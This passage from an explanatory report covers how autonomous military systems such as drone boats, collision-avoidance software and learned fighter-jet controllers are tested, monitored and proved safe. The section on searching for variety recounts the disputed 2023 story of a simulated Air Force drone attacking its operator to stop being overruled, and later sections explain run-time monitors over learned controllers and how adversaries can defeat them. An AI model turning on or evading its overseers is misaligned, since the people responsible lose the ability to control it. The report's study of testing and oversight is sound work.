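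The 2010 guide describes a partial remedy, the sequence-covering array, which is a set of tests that includes every order of any two or three events. Covering pairs of events takes only two tests, one with all the events in any order and one with that order reversed. But the array does not cover the length of the gaps between events, and 29 seconds without a signal has a very different effect from 31.

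One run of each test is enough only if the system does the same thing every time. Waves, radar noise and some software vary from run to run. If a combination causes a failure one time in ten, testers need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Repeating each of the boat's 64 tests 29 times takes 1,856 runs, more than trying every joint mode once would take. For a failure that happens one time in a hundred, the total is about 19,000. At an hour a run, that would keep one boat at sea for more than two years, so testers would have to do most of the runs in a simulator.

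## Simulation: searching for rare outcomes and measuring their spread

Ten computers could finish those 19,000 runs in about 32 hours if each run took a minute, with no risk to the boat or anyone near it. Testers can also randomize each simulated patrol's weather, traffic and radio coverage instead of limiting them to a few settings, but most random patrols are uneventful.

Suppose the trawler incident needed four conditions: a vessel approaching head on, a headland on the side the boat turns towards, a vessel bound for the same inshore channel, and heavy traffic near the harbour. If each occurs independently on one patrol in ten, all four occur together on one patrol in 10,000. Testers would need about 30,000 random patrols for a 95% chance of seeing the incident at least once. Two more such conditions would raise that to three million.

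The best-known figure of this type is a RAND Corporation estimate that self-driving cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Crashes with human drivers cause about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and measuring that rate to within 20% requires enough miles for about 96 deaths to occur. *Never feed it after midnight* (Moylan, 2020), a paper from a British simulation company, cites the estimate and adds that the miles must resemble the cars' real use, since billions of miles on a race track would not show that the cars are safe on city streets.

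### No agreed sample of a war

Researchers can learn what city streets are like by recording them. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a paper for the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research organisation that advises the US government, argues that testers cannot use this method to learn what conditions autonomous military systems will face. A system's decision depends on its current inputs, memory, mission and available actions. Nobody knows how often each combination of these will occur in service, so testers cannot draw a representative sample. The paper says this would be true "even in the absence of an adversary".

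An enemy can change the patrol boat's failure rate overnight by changing how often it jams the boat, even though the boat and the simulator stay the same. Suppose the boat fails on one in 20 jammed patrols and never fails without jamming. If the enemy jams one patrol in 100, the boat fails on one patrol in 2,000. If the enemy jams every second patrol, the boat fails on one in 40.

Sparrow and colleagues do not apply the argument to simple automatic functions such as anti-lock brakes, which compare a few sensor readings with fixed thresholds. For more complex systems, IDA concludes elsewhere that the normal sequence of diagnostic, operational and acceptance tests cannot cover every situation in which the system might have to make a decision.

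Random simulation is still useful if testers state what they assumed. They can report one failure rate for light jamming and another for heavy jamming, and leave commanders to judge which is closer to the war they expect. A single failure rate for "wartime" would hide the assumption about how much jamming to expect.

Sparrow and colleagues recommend searching for problems deliberately instead of relying on sampling to reveal them. They warn that no general theory predicts which situations will produce emergent behaviour, or how large the affected areas are. A search can therefore find failures faster than random runs, but it cannot show that none remain.

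### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely way a system could fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) treats the simulator as a Markov decision process, a standard model of making choices in steps. At each step, a search program chooses how the system's surroundings behave, with the aim of making the system fail.

Each run starts from a fixed situation. At every time step, the program chooses a disturbance, which is anything the system does not control, such as a gust of wind or another vessel's turn. The system reacts as it normally would, and the simulator works out the next state. The run ends when a failure occurs or time runs out. The program receives a reward at each step:

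- log p(x | s) at every step before the end, where p(x | s) is the probability (or, for continuous quantities, the probability density) of disturbance x in state s
- a fixed bonus if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without one, where d is the miss distance, such as how close two vessels came

The program uses the miss distance to measure whether it is getting closer to a collision. The logarithms steer it toward likely failures, because adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose one route to a collision needs three disturbances with probabilities of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, and another needs a single disturbance with a probability of 0.001. The logarithms add up to −5.3 for the first route and −6.9 for the second, so the program favors the first. Without the logarithms, it might report only absurd failures, such as an oncoming car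 that swerves at the last moment.

The program learns over repeated runs. It returns more often to disturbances that have earned high rewards, but still tries neglected ones in case they earn more. Some simulators don't reveal their internal state or accept disturbances directly. For these, the program chooses the seeds, the numbers that start the simulator's random-number generator. The same seeds always produce the same run, so engineers can replay any failure exactly.

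Lee and colleagues used the method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when aircraft come too close. They defined a failure as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search controlled how the pilots flew when they were not following an instruction. They assumed that sensors were perfect and that pilots began to obey the first instruction after exactly five seconds.

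The search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 starting situations with two aircraft and in 25 of 100 with three. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft situations, random simulation with the same computing time found none.

Few of the near-collisions had a single cause. In one, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to an instruction to climb, so the climb took that pilot's aircraft towards the other. The interaction was clearer in the tests with three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. With three aircraft, each could receive conflicting messages from the other two, and the system then told all three to climb at the same rate. They drew closer without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

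A later version of ACAS X had a near-collision in roughly one in 5,700 of about six million random encounters from a statistical model of US air traffic, so the 18 near-collisions should not be read as an 18% failure rate. Both that model and the probabilities used in the search came from a large body of radar records. No comparable records exist for drone boats at war. Testers could still use the method on the patrol boat with probabilities supplied by naval officers, but its ranking of failures would be only as accurate as the officers' guesses.

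The reward also does not depend on how severe a failure is, so once the program has found a collision, it searches for a more likely one rather than a worse one. Testers who care about severity would have to run a separate search for each kind of harm.

### Searching for differences between two systems

Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators side by side with the same seeds, one with ACAS X and the other with TCAS, the older system it was to replace. They rewarded the program when one system failed and the other did not. In 2,700 starting situations, it found 28 near-collisions that happened only with ACAS X and 39 only with TCAS.

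This version is especially suited to studying interactions. One simulator could run the patrol boat with all five functions, and the other with return on lost link switched off. The search would look directly for situations in which adding that function causes the failure. The matched runs in the SafeDrive study also compared the full system with a reduced one, but only after a search of the full system had found a failure.

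### Searching for boundaries

Testers can also search for situations where a small change produces a large change in the system's behaviour. Mullins, Stankiewicz and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory developed the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) because military test ranges can run very few live tests of increasingly complex systems. Naval test sites have used it on uncrewed underwater vehicles.

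A search of this kind begins with a modest number of simulated missions. A statistical model then predicts the outcomes of new missions. The program picks its next missions where the model predicts a sharp change or where its predictions are uncertain, adds the results to the model and repeats the process. It ends with a map of the regions where the vehicle behaves the same way and the boundaries between them.

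Suppose only the trawler's speed varies, and the encounter ends harmlessly at 4 knots but with the gun pointed at the trawler's wheelhouse at 12. If the outcome changes only once between those speeds, four more runs will locate the boundary to within half a knot, because each run halves the remaining range. Testing every half-knot would take 15 runs. Engineers can then compare two almost identical runs with different endings and see which function's decision changed. A commander can use the boundary as an operating limit, and UST Media, a trade publisher, describes RAPT as a way to identify safe operating envelopes.

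*Automated generation of diverse and challenging scenarios for test and evaluation* (2017) explains why such boundaries matter for combined functions. A system whose parts all meet their requirements is especially likely to fail its mission when it must choose between objectives it cannot both meet. The patrol boat cannot both keep clear of the trawler and hold its planned route, so a slight difference in distance may change which one it does.

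*ScenePilot* (2026), a method for testing self-driving cars, concentrates on traffic situations that are physically possible to survive but that the car's software cannot handle. This excludes both trivial tests and collisions that no driver could have avoided.

Boundary searches work best when a region of failures is large enough for an early run to land in or near it. A boundary search could easily have missed the narrow region of failures in the Norwegian search-vessel study.

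### Searching for variety

A search that rewards only failure may find the same failure over and over. The 28 near-collisions that occurred only with ACAS X came from ten starting situations. To find more varied failures, a program can add an extra reward for failures that differ from those already found, or divide the possible situations into cells and keep the worst run from each.

Running fewer simulations may reduce the variety of outcomes that testers find. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) trains a neural network to predict how close a drone will come to obstacles, so that testers can simulate only the most promising layouts. The paper also examines how this filtering affects the diversity of the tests. A network that has learned to recognise one kind of near miss may discard layouts that would have produced another.

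A search for variety will sometimes produce behaviour that may alarm people. In June 2023, newspapers reported that a US Air Force drone had "killed" its operator in a simulation because the operator kept stopping it from attacking its targets. The Air Force denied running any such simulation, and the colonel who had told the story said it was a thought experiment. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, argued that even if the story had been true, finding such behaviour is one of the main reasons to test. If every strange result leads to calls to cancel the project, developers will have a reason to hide such results.

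### From runs to outcome variety

Searches reveal what can happen. To estimate how varied a system's outcomes are, testers also need to know how often each one happens, which takes five steps:

1. List the classes of outcome that matter, including any that searches have revealed, and add a class for "other".
2. Draw missions at random from a stated distribution and simulate them.
3. Assign each run to a class. Group similar runs within "other" and inspect them for new classes.
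4. Count the runs in each class, and calculate its share and margin of error.
5. Repeat the exercise with each function alone, using the same missions.

*Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues, 2026) shows how grouping failures can work. The researchers tested Drone Response, search-and-rescue software from the University of Notre Dame, in 11,160 simulated flights. In most of them, a simulated pilot took control or changed the drone's mode at a chosen moment. A clustering program grouped the 77 resulting failures by similar settings, and the researchers ran further tests around the most and least typical failure in each group. This left 11 distinct cases. The software's lead architect helped confirm eight of them, and the other three came from mistakes in the rules for judging the tests.

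In one confirmed case, the drone ignored a pilot who tried to take control during take-off. This happened in all 20 runs when the command came within the first second, in 65% of runs when it came between one and five seconds, and in none when it came later. The drone takes off in one autopilot mode and then switches to another, and it reliably obeyed the command only after the switch. The developers had found one of the eight problems in 18 months of ordinary work, which included thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of flights.

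In an invented example of the remaining steps, testers simulate 1,000 patrols by the patrol boat with all five functions running. They also simulate 1,000 patrols with each function running alone, while a script supplies correct inputs in place of the other four.

| Outcome | One function alone (5,000 patrols) | All five functions (1,000 patrols) |
|---|---|---|
| Returns on schedule | 4,890 | 901 |
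| Returns late | 80 | 42 |
| Needs a tow | 30 | 18 |
| Blocks another vessel's path | 0 | 31 |
| Trains its gun on a harmless vessel | 0 | 6 |
| Runs aground | 0 | 1 |
| Strays into a firing range | 0 | 1 |

The effective number of outcomes, the entropy-based measure described earlier, rises from 1.1 to 1.6. The zero counts are more informative. If combining the functions made no difference to how often the gun points at a harmless vessel, the chance that all six cases would fall among the 1,000 combined patrols would be about one in 47,000, so testers can be confident that this outcome comes from an interaction. The single grounding is much weaker evidence of an interaction, because it would fall among the combined patrols one time in six by chance.

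The margins of error are wide for rare outcomes. Six cases in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate between about 0.2% and 1.3%.

Runs from a search cannot go into the table uncorrected, because the search makes failures more common than they would be in real patrols. Testers can correct for this if they know how much the search changed the odds. Suppose jamming affects one patrol in 100 but the testers simulate it in half of their runs. Each jammed run then counts as 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02 of a run. If 300 of 1,000 runs are jammed and end with the gun aimed at a harmless vessel, and no other runs end that way, the estimated rate is 300 × 0.02 ÷ 1,000 = 0.6%. The correction requires the true rate of jamming, so IDA's objection applies to it too.

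### How the choice of classes changes the answer

The patrol boat's figure of 1.6 effective outcomes depends on the seven classes in the table, and changing the classes changes the figure even when the boat behaves identically. If testers use only two classes, "returns on schedule" and "anything else", the same 1,000 patrols give 1.4. If they keep all seven but divide the 901 punctual returns equally among four routes home, the result is 5.5.

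Testers should therefore choose classes by their consequences for crews, commanders and bystanders, and settle them before seeing the results. The route home, for example, matters only if one route passes through a fishing ground. When testers compare two versions of the boat, they should also check whether a coarser or finer set of classes reverses the result.

Engineers still have to make this choice when they use clustering software, because it groups runs by whatever measurements they give it. Chambers and colleagues grouped failures by test settings, which brings together failures with similar causes. Grouping them by where the drone ended up would collect those with similar effects instead, and might produce a different number of groups.

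### Outcomes not yet seen

The two outcomes that occurred only once in the combined patrols suggest that there may be others not yet seen. A standard estimate of the chance that the next patrol will produce a new kind of outcome is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of runs. Here it is 2 in 1,000. I. J. Good published this estimate in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. The reasoning is that if new kinds were still turning up often, many of the known ones would have appeared only once.

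Sorting outcomes into finer classes raises this estimate because more classes then contain only a single run. The estimate also covers only outcomes the simulator can produce, and the simulator may not model a tow line.

For a continuous result such as distance, testers do not need classes. *Testing Self Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics* turns test results into a limit on performance with a stated level of confidence. In the simplest case, if the boat never came within 40 metres of another vessel in 1,000 random patrols, testers can be 95% confident that it would come that close on no more than about 0.3% of further patrols of the same kind.

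### Do simulated failures recur in live tests?

A simulator can miss real failures or produce false ones. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, found both errors with one small car on indoor tracks. They tested modular driving software, which had separate parts for detecting obstacles, planning and steering, and end-to-end software, which used one neural network to turn camera images into driving commands.

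They ran each system in the real world, in a full simulation, in a real car with simulated sensor data, and in a real car with simulated objects added to its real sensor data, which they call mixed reality. The table gives the number of failed runs in the three comparisons that had any.

| Test | Real world | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular system, difficult obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
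| End-to-end system, difficult obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end system, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |

The numbers are small, but the mismatches are too large and consistent to dismiss. When the researchers gave the modular system the obstacles' true positions, it passed every run in both the real world and the simulation. Its failures therefore came from errors in detecting obstacles, and the simulation had made detection too easy.

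This result refines a suggestion from Sparrow and colleagues that a crude model of the surroundings could be enough to judge a system's decisions if the sensor data had the right format. That seems reasonable for testing planning, but not for testing whether the system can recognise a trawler. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies that test self-driving systems, likewise said that a simulator good enough for planning may be unsuitable for testing sensors or hardware timing.

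Chambers and colleagues tested six of their eight confirmed simulated failures outdoors on a real drone. They left out one because they could not control satellite signals and another because it might have caused a crash. Four of the six failures recurred, including one in which the drone switched rapidly between two modes and the pilot had to save it. In the other two cases, the real drone obeyed commands that the simulated drone had ignored or obeyed late.

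Both of those cases involved the geofence, the function that keeps the drone inside a permitted area. Tests that combined the geofence with a pilot's commands produced three failures, and only one of them recurred. All three failures from the other tests recurred. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but simulators may well be least accurate where functions interact, because each function's model can be accurate on its own and still respond wrongly to another.

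*FlightDiffusion* (2025) reports better agreement. A drone performed nine manoeuvres 20 times each in simulation and in reality, and the success rates did not differ significantly. But a comparison of only nine pairs of rates could miss a moderate difference, and equal rates do not mean that the same situations caused the failures. In the small-car study, the two systems together failed five of 13 simulated runs with difficult obstacles and four of 13 real ones, although the simulation was badly wrong about both systems.

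Most research does not establish whether simulated and real tests give the same result. In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies and found that only 61 measured more than one kind of agreement between simulation and reality, such as both the realism of sensor data and the safety of the result. A simulator's images can become more lifelike without its test results becoming more accurate. *White paper* (2026), on applying civilian software research to defence, calls for ways to determine when simulated failures are likely to occur in operations.

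For the patrol boat, mixed reality looks like the most promising compromise. To check a simulation, a navy could send the real boat to sea with an empty gun and add a simulated trawler to its radar and camera data, which avoids pointing a loaded gun at a fishing crew.

Testers should use some of this sea time to repeat patrols that succeeded in simulation. Chambers and colleagues repeated only the failures, which can reveal false alarms but not failures the simulation missed. Suppose the boat fails 10% of simulated patrols. When testers repeat 20 of those failures and 80 of the successes at sea, the boat fails 13 of the first group and 2 of the second. The corrected failure rate is 0.10 × 0.65 + 0.90 × 0.025, or about 9%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the simulated successes, because they make up nine-tenths of all patrols. Two failures in 80 are compatible with a true failure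 rate between 0.3% and 9% for this group, and that range alone could put the boat's overall failure rate between 7% and 14%.

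## Proof and run-time limits

Running more patrols would narrow that range, but even a million successful patrols could not show that an outcome is impossible. A proof can show this for a stated model of the boat. Engineers write down the states the boat can be in and the rules for changing from one state to another, then show that no permitted sequence of changes ends in the outcome they want to exclude.

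### Checking every sequence of modes

A model checker is a program that starts from the initial state and follows every permitted move until it finds no new states. If it reaches a forbidden state, it lists the moves that led there.

For example, the patrol boat's return on lost link can be idle, counting down its 30 seconds, or returning, and its engagement control can have the gun stowed or trained on a vessel. The designers want to exclude one of the six joint states, the one in which the boat is returning with its gun trained, so they add an interlock that keeps a stowed gun stowed while the boat is returning. They test it by cutting the radio, waiting for the boat to turn for home and presenting a possible attacker, and the gun stays stowed.

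The model checker still finds a route to the forbidden state:

1. The boat is on patrol with a working link, and the gun swings towards a possible attacker.
2. The link fails, and the countdown starts.
3. Thirty seconds later, the boat heads home with the gun still trained.

The interlock has no effect on a gun that is already out. If the designers add a rule that starting the return also stows the gun, the checker reaches the other five states but never the forbidden one. An ordinary covering array could miss the original fault because it does not account for the order of events, while the checker tries every order.

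A checker could work through the boat's 1,024 joint modes almost instantly, but the modes alone do not determine what the boat does next. If the model also includes the countdown in whole seconds (31 values) and one of four labels for each of ten contacts, it has 1,024 × 31 × 4¹⁰ states, or about 33 billion. An eleventh contact would quadruple that number. Modern checkers save work by handling large groups of states together, but engineers usually have to simplify the model as well, and each simplification could remove the fault they are looking for.

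### Contracts between functions

Engineers can prove each function separately instead of building one enormous model. An assume-guarantee contract specifies the result a function must produce if its inputs meet a condition. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) notes that a supplier can then develop the component independently of the others.

For example, collision avoidance might guarantee a distance of at least 50 metres from other vessels, provided the boat never exceeds ten knots. Route planning might guarantee that it never commands more than ten knots. The proof for the whole boat must then show that each condition follows from another function's guarantee or from a stated assumption about the surroundings.

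*A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts* (2021) counts a contract as met if its assumption is false or its guarantee is true. A function whose assumption is false therefore meets its contract even if its guarantee is false, which is a problem when two functions' guarantees depend on each other. Suppose a boat's route planning function receives its coverage map by radio, so it guarantees a route within radio coverage only if the boat is in coverage. The collision avoidance function guarantees that the boat will stay in coverage only if the route is in coverage.

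| Boat in coverage? | Route in coverage? | Route planning's contract | Collision avoidance's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Met | Met |
| Yes | No | Broken | Met |
| No | Yes | Met | Broken |
| No | No | Met | Met |

In the last row, both functions have met their contracts, yet the boat is out of contact on a route that will keep it out of contact, as it was in the inshore channel. An engineer who argued that each function's promise secures the other's condition would be reasoning in a circle.

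Adding time steps can repair the argument. The boat must start within radio coverage, on a route that is also covered, and each function must meet its guarantee at the next step if the other has met its own so far. Then neither can be the first to fail. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (2025) uses contracts that apply at every time step and proves them with an inductive invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every step preserves. The proof would fail for the patrol boat, but the attempt would be useful because it would show that collision avoidance has no data on radio coverage, so its supplier could not give the guarantee.

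### A simple monitor over a complicated function

Some functions, such as large neural networks, are too complicated to prove in this way. Engineers can leave such a function unproved and add a run-time monitor, which switches control to a simple backup controller when the system is about to break a limit. They then need to prove only the monitor, the switch and the backup. ASTM's standard for uncrewed aircraft (2021) describes this arrangement and includes a machine-learning autopilot as an example.

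Collins Aerospace's *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) describes a demonstration in which engineers deliberately trained a controller badly, using only morning data, then ran it at 4 p.m. The monitor intervened to keep the system safe. The engineers also used a software tool to verify the contracts between the parts.

A monitor has to act while the backup can still work. One method is to keep simulating the backup manoeuvre from the system's current position and speed. The main function stays in control as long as the simulated manoeuvre remains within the limits and ends in a state that the backup can hold indefinitely. If the patrol boat is travelling at ten knots and can slow by a quarter of a metre per second each second, it needs about 53 metres to stop, so a monitor that stops it at a boundary must take over at least that far away.

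### When two sound monitors conflict

Perrow's objection that safeguards add complexity is easiest to see when a boat has more than one monitor. Suppose one monitor keeps the patrol boat out of a firing range to starboard, another keeps it clear of other vessels, and a trawler is closing from port. The table gives each monitor's margin, in invented units, for three commands. A monitor allows a command only if its margin is positive.

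| Command | Firing-range margin | Collision margin | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn to port | +2 | −3 | −3 |
| Hold course | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Turn to starboard | −1 | +2 | −1 |

Each monitor allows at least one command, so each could pass a proof on its own. Together they allow none. *Backup Control Barrier Functions with Memory for Online Set Expansion* (2026) gives a condition that excludes such conflicts. In simplified notation, every safe state x must satisfy:

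max over u of [ min over i of mᵢ(x, u) ] > 0

Here u is any command the system can physically carry out, and mᵢ is the margin for limit i. In the table, the left-hand side is −1.

*Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) proves that, in its model of robot teams, safety can fail only after some robot's limits have become impossible to satisfy together. Engineers who trust their model and controllers should therefore focus on finding such conflicts.

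The remedy for a conflict depends on its cause. *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) distinguishes cases in which no controller could keep the system safe from those in which only the mathematical description of the limit is at fault. If the firing-range monitor makes the boat turn back half a kilometre early, engineers may be able to remove the conflict by relaxing the monitor. If the trawler is fast and the channel is narrow, they may have to keep the boat out of the channel.

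### Priority rules and joint design

When limits conflict, a priority rule enforces the more important one. NASA used such a rule in software that combines separate monitors for terrain, other aircraft and airspace boundaries. Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, favour several simple monitors over one complex monitor because simple monitors are more robust and easier to verify. When the monitors call for different manoeuvres, a component called the Moral Compass selects the one that addresses the most serious potential consequence, so protecting human life can take priority over saving the aircraft.

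*Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021) reports that the software resolved conflicts when several hazards arose at once. This evidence comes from simulators because, according to NASA, the pandemic kept the team from completing flight tests.

Under such a rule, the patrol boat would enter the firing range to avoid hitting the trawler. That is sensible if the range is empty, but the boat may not have that information. The rule also gives no weight to the limit it overrides, which is why researchers looked for compromises between commands in small drones.

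Joint design aims to keep the system out of states where its limits conflict. For example, the patrol boat could slow down before it was caught between the trawler and the range. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves that certain sets of upper and lower limits are compatible if the controls can change each limited quantity independently. A boat that can only steer does not meet this condition, because turning the rudder changes its distance from both the range and the trawler. The throttle would give it a second control. *SafeSpace* (2026) combines safe regions so that only the limits active at a given moment have to be compatible.

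### Collision avoidance on the F-16

Since 2014, the US Air Force has used a run-time monitor on F-16s called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which compares the jet's predicted path with the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it takes control from the pilot, rolls the wings level and pulls up. Defense Update's *Air Force Research Lab Completes Ground Collision Avoidance Flight Tests* reports more than 1,600 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights. By 2023, the system had saved 13 pilots in 12 F-16s, according to *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023). In September 2026, Aviation Week reported that the US Navy was about to add it to its Super Hornet and Growler jets, and NEWSru.co.il reported in December that Israel would soon fit it to its F-16s.

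Engineers call an unnecessary or badly timed intervention a nuisance activation. One could ruin a low-level attack, and a pilot who expects more of them may switch the system off. Lyons, Ho and colleagues found that test pilots' trust in Auto GCAS depended on its avoiding them. The 1,600 recoveries are strong evidence that the system can pull a jet up, but they do not measure how often it interferes. Even if the 141 hours of test flights had included no nuisance activations, the true rate could still have been as high as one every 47 hours, by the rule of three.

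Avoiding other aircraft is harder because fighter pilots fly close together on purpose. In *Automatic Aircraft Collision Avoidance Algorithm Design for Fighter Aircraft*, Turner, Lehmann and colleagues (2012) ranked the aims of a second system, Auto ACAS: do no harm, do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. They reasoned that partial protection is worth more than full protection that pilots reject. Training rules usually keep fighters at least 500 feet apart, so Auto ACAS acts only when even its own sharp manoeuvre will leave them closer than that.

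Each jet predicts up to three escape manoeuvres and shares them by data link. Four jets can therefore have 3⁴ = 81 combinations to compare, and each jet independently chooses the combination that separates them best. The jets reconsider only at intervals, because if they did so continuously, delays in the link could leave them with mismatched choices. They manoeuvre when their predicted paths, widened to allow for error, first touch. If the paths already overlap, the system does nothing, because a bad combination of manoeuvres could make matters worse.

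FlightGlobal's *"Very different" version of civil system provides last-minute automatic avoidance* reports that 343 of 586 runs with an early version of the avoidance system succeeded. Some of the other runs may have failed only because the pilots set up the encounter incorrectly, but Turner and colleagues also mention data-link failures and manoeuvres that pilots found unacceptable.

The ground and air systems can conflict too. Air avoidance might send a jet down towards a ridge, and ground avoidance might then pull it up into the aircraft it had just avoided. Auto ICAS combines the two systems using a priority rule and joint design. Norris explains in *Integrated Collision Avoidance System Undergoing Phased USAF Testing* that ground avoidance has priority, while air avoidance takes account of terrain so that it never selects a manoeuvre that ground avoidance would have to correct.

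In *Inside View*, Norris describes flying in one of the tests. Two F-16s flew head-on towards each other between two peaks. They were 1,200 feet apart in altitude, but the software ignored this separation. Both turned right in a 5 g climb and avoided the mountains and each other. On the first attempt at another encounter, neither jet manoeuvred because both had already entered the system's exclusion zones. The testers also flew mock gun attacks with the system disconnected from the controls but able to sound a warning. It gave no warning, even when the jets came within 375 feet of each other.

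These results suggest that a ranked, jointly designed pair of monitors can work in difficult conditions. However, Aviation Week's *Next Steps For Auto-Integrated Collision Avoidance On F-16* reported that the Air Force had no official requirement for the pair, and AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, named a gap in the operational data link as the remaining technical obstacle to putting it into service.

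### Several limits, one backup turn

In September 2024, a team tested a monitor called Guardrails on the X-62A, an F-16 modified for experiments. The monitor enforced a boundary, upper and lower altitude limits, and a limit on g-force, separately and together. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports five flights and 14 tests, with a human pilot deliberately trying to break the limits.

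Guardrails combines the boundary and altitude limits by tracking whichever is closest to failing. Its one backup manoeuvre is a level turn through 180 degrees, which takes the jet away from the boundary without changing its altitude. The monitor limits g-force separately, by capping the command. It doesn't switch abruptly to the backup but blends the two sets of commands:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command, with λ = e^(−βh)

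Here h is the safety margin, and β sets how sharply the backup takes over. With β = 1, the backup's share is 5% at a margin of 3, 61% at a margin of 0.5 and 100% at the limit.

The limits affect each other even in this tidy design. In a level turn, the load in g is 1 divided by the cosine of the bank angle, so a 4 g limit allows about 75.5 degrees of bank. At 200 metres a second, the tightest level turn has a radius of about 1.05 kilometres. Lowering the limit to 2 g to protect the pilot would increase the radius to 2.35 kilometres, and the monitor would have to start turning the jet more than a kilometre earlier.

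Singletary, who runs a company that develops such safety software, and the other researchers count all 14 tests as successes. The jet stayed within its boundary and altitude limits but exceeded the g limit by fractions of a g. The model behind the proof treated the jet as a single point in still air whose g-force followed commands with a simple lag. The real jet's response was more complicated. Near the altitude limits, the jet bobbed up and down as control shifted between the pilot and the backup. The guardrails began to intervene relatively far from the altitude floor, which could annoy pilots in operational use.

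Some tests also involved rapid losses of speed, which none of the limits covered. The researchers suggest adding limits on pitch and on the angle at which the wings meet the air. Each new limit would have to be compatible with the existing ones.

### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The X-62A had already flown under the control of machine-learning programs. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the programs learned to dogfight through billions of simulations. In September 2023, they flew against a human pilot in an F-16, and the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the programs off but never had to, according to AVweb's *DARPA Teaches AI How To Dogfight*. The results of the dogfights are classified. After early flights, a DARPA official said in a statement carried by SpaceWar that there had been no major problems,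 but that the flights had differed from simulation in some ways.

Edwards Air Force Base, which hosted the flights, counts 21 test flights in all, while Air & Space Forces Magazine says 21 flights came before the dogfights. If the safety pilots did not intervene in 21 flights, the true rate could still be about one intervention in every eight flights. That figure assumes the software stayed the same, but the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical code during the programme. The flights show that a learned controller can fly a fighter close to another aircraft under supervision. The team tested Guardrails with a human flying, so the flights did not test it over a learned controller.

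### What a proof covers

AI systems can now write much of a machine-checked proof, so a navy that could once afford to prove only the monitor in a weapon's software might now also prove the mode logic and much of the ordinary code around it. Engineers don't have to trust the AI, because a separate program checks every step. But that program does not test whether the engineers chose the right property to prove or whether their model matches the boat. In the model with the gun, starting the return stows the gun instantly. If the real gun takes ten seconds to stow, the boat spends ten seconds in the state that the proof excluded.

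An enemy can also make the proof's assumptions false. A boundary monitor relies on the boat's reported position, so a false satellite signal could lead the boat across the boundary even though the proof is valid. An enemy who knows that the boat always gives way at 50 metres can use small craft to herd it wherever they like. Engineers can model such behaviour only if they anticipate it, and a monitor that must withstand every possible enemy action may restrict the boat so much that it can barely operate.

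The limits in these flight tests were on position, altitude and g-force, which instruments can measure. Whether a target is lawful depends on what it is, what its crew is doing and who else is nearby, and nobody has a formula for that. Engineers could prove that the patrol boat never trains its gun on a vessel labelled "fishing", but the gun would still have turned towards the trawler because contact classification had changed the label.

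## What official rules require and what reviews of practice found

Official rules determine how much analysis, testing and proof a navy needs before it fields a boat like the imagined patrol boat. The best-known public rule is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, which replaced a 2012 version. It covers both autonomous weapons and semi-autonomous ones, which attack only targets an operator has selected. The patrol boat is semi-autonomous because its gun fires only with the operator's authorisation.

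Both kinds must go through realistic testing, "including analysis of unanticipated emergent behavior". This phrase is the closest the directive comes to requiring tests of how functions affect one another. The directive does not define emergent behaviour, specify a method for analysing it or set a minimum amount of analysis, so a programme might meet the requirement with a million simulated patrols or with a two-day workshop. The only interaction the directive names is "faulty human-machine interaction", which it lists as a possible cause of failure.

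The directive's definition of failure covers any inability "to perform as intended or designed", so a system can fail even when all its parts work. But the directive describes minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level, meaning uses of force against something the commander or operator did not mean to attack. The loss of the F/A-18 in 2003 would count as an unintended engagement, but the trawler incident probably would not, because the boat pointed its gun without firing.

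The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, so its testing rules did not cover the drone boats in the California trials of 2025, which carried no weapons. If a navy later arms such a boat, the rules apply to the armed version, but by then the steering and lost-link software may be years old, and its developers may consider it proven.

### Which weapons need senior approval

Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. They check, among other things, that the design limits the risk of failure, that testing included possible enemy actions, and that someone will watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use.

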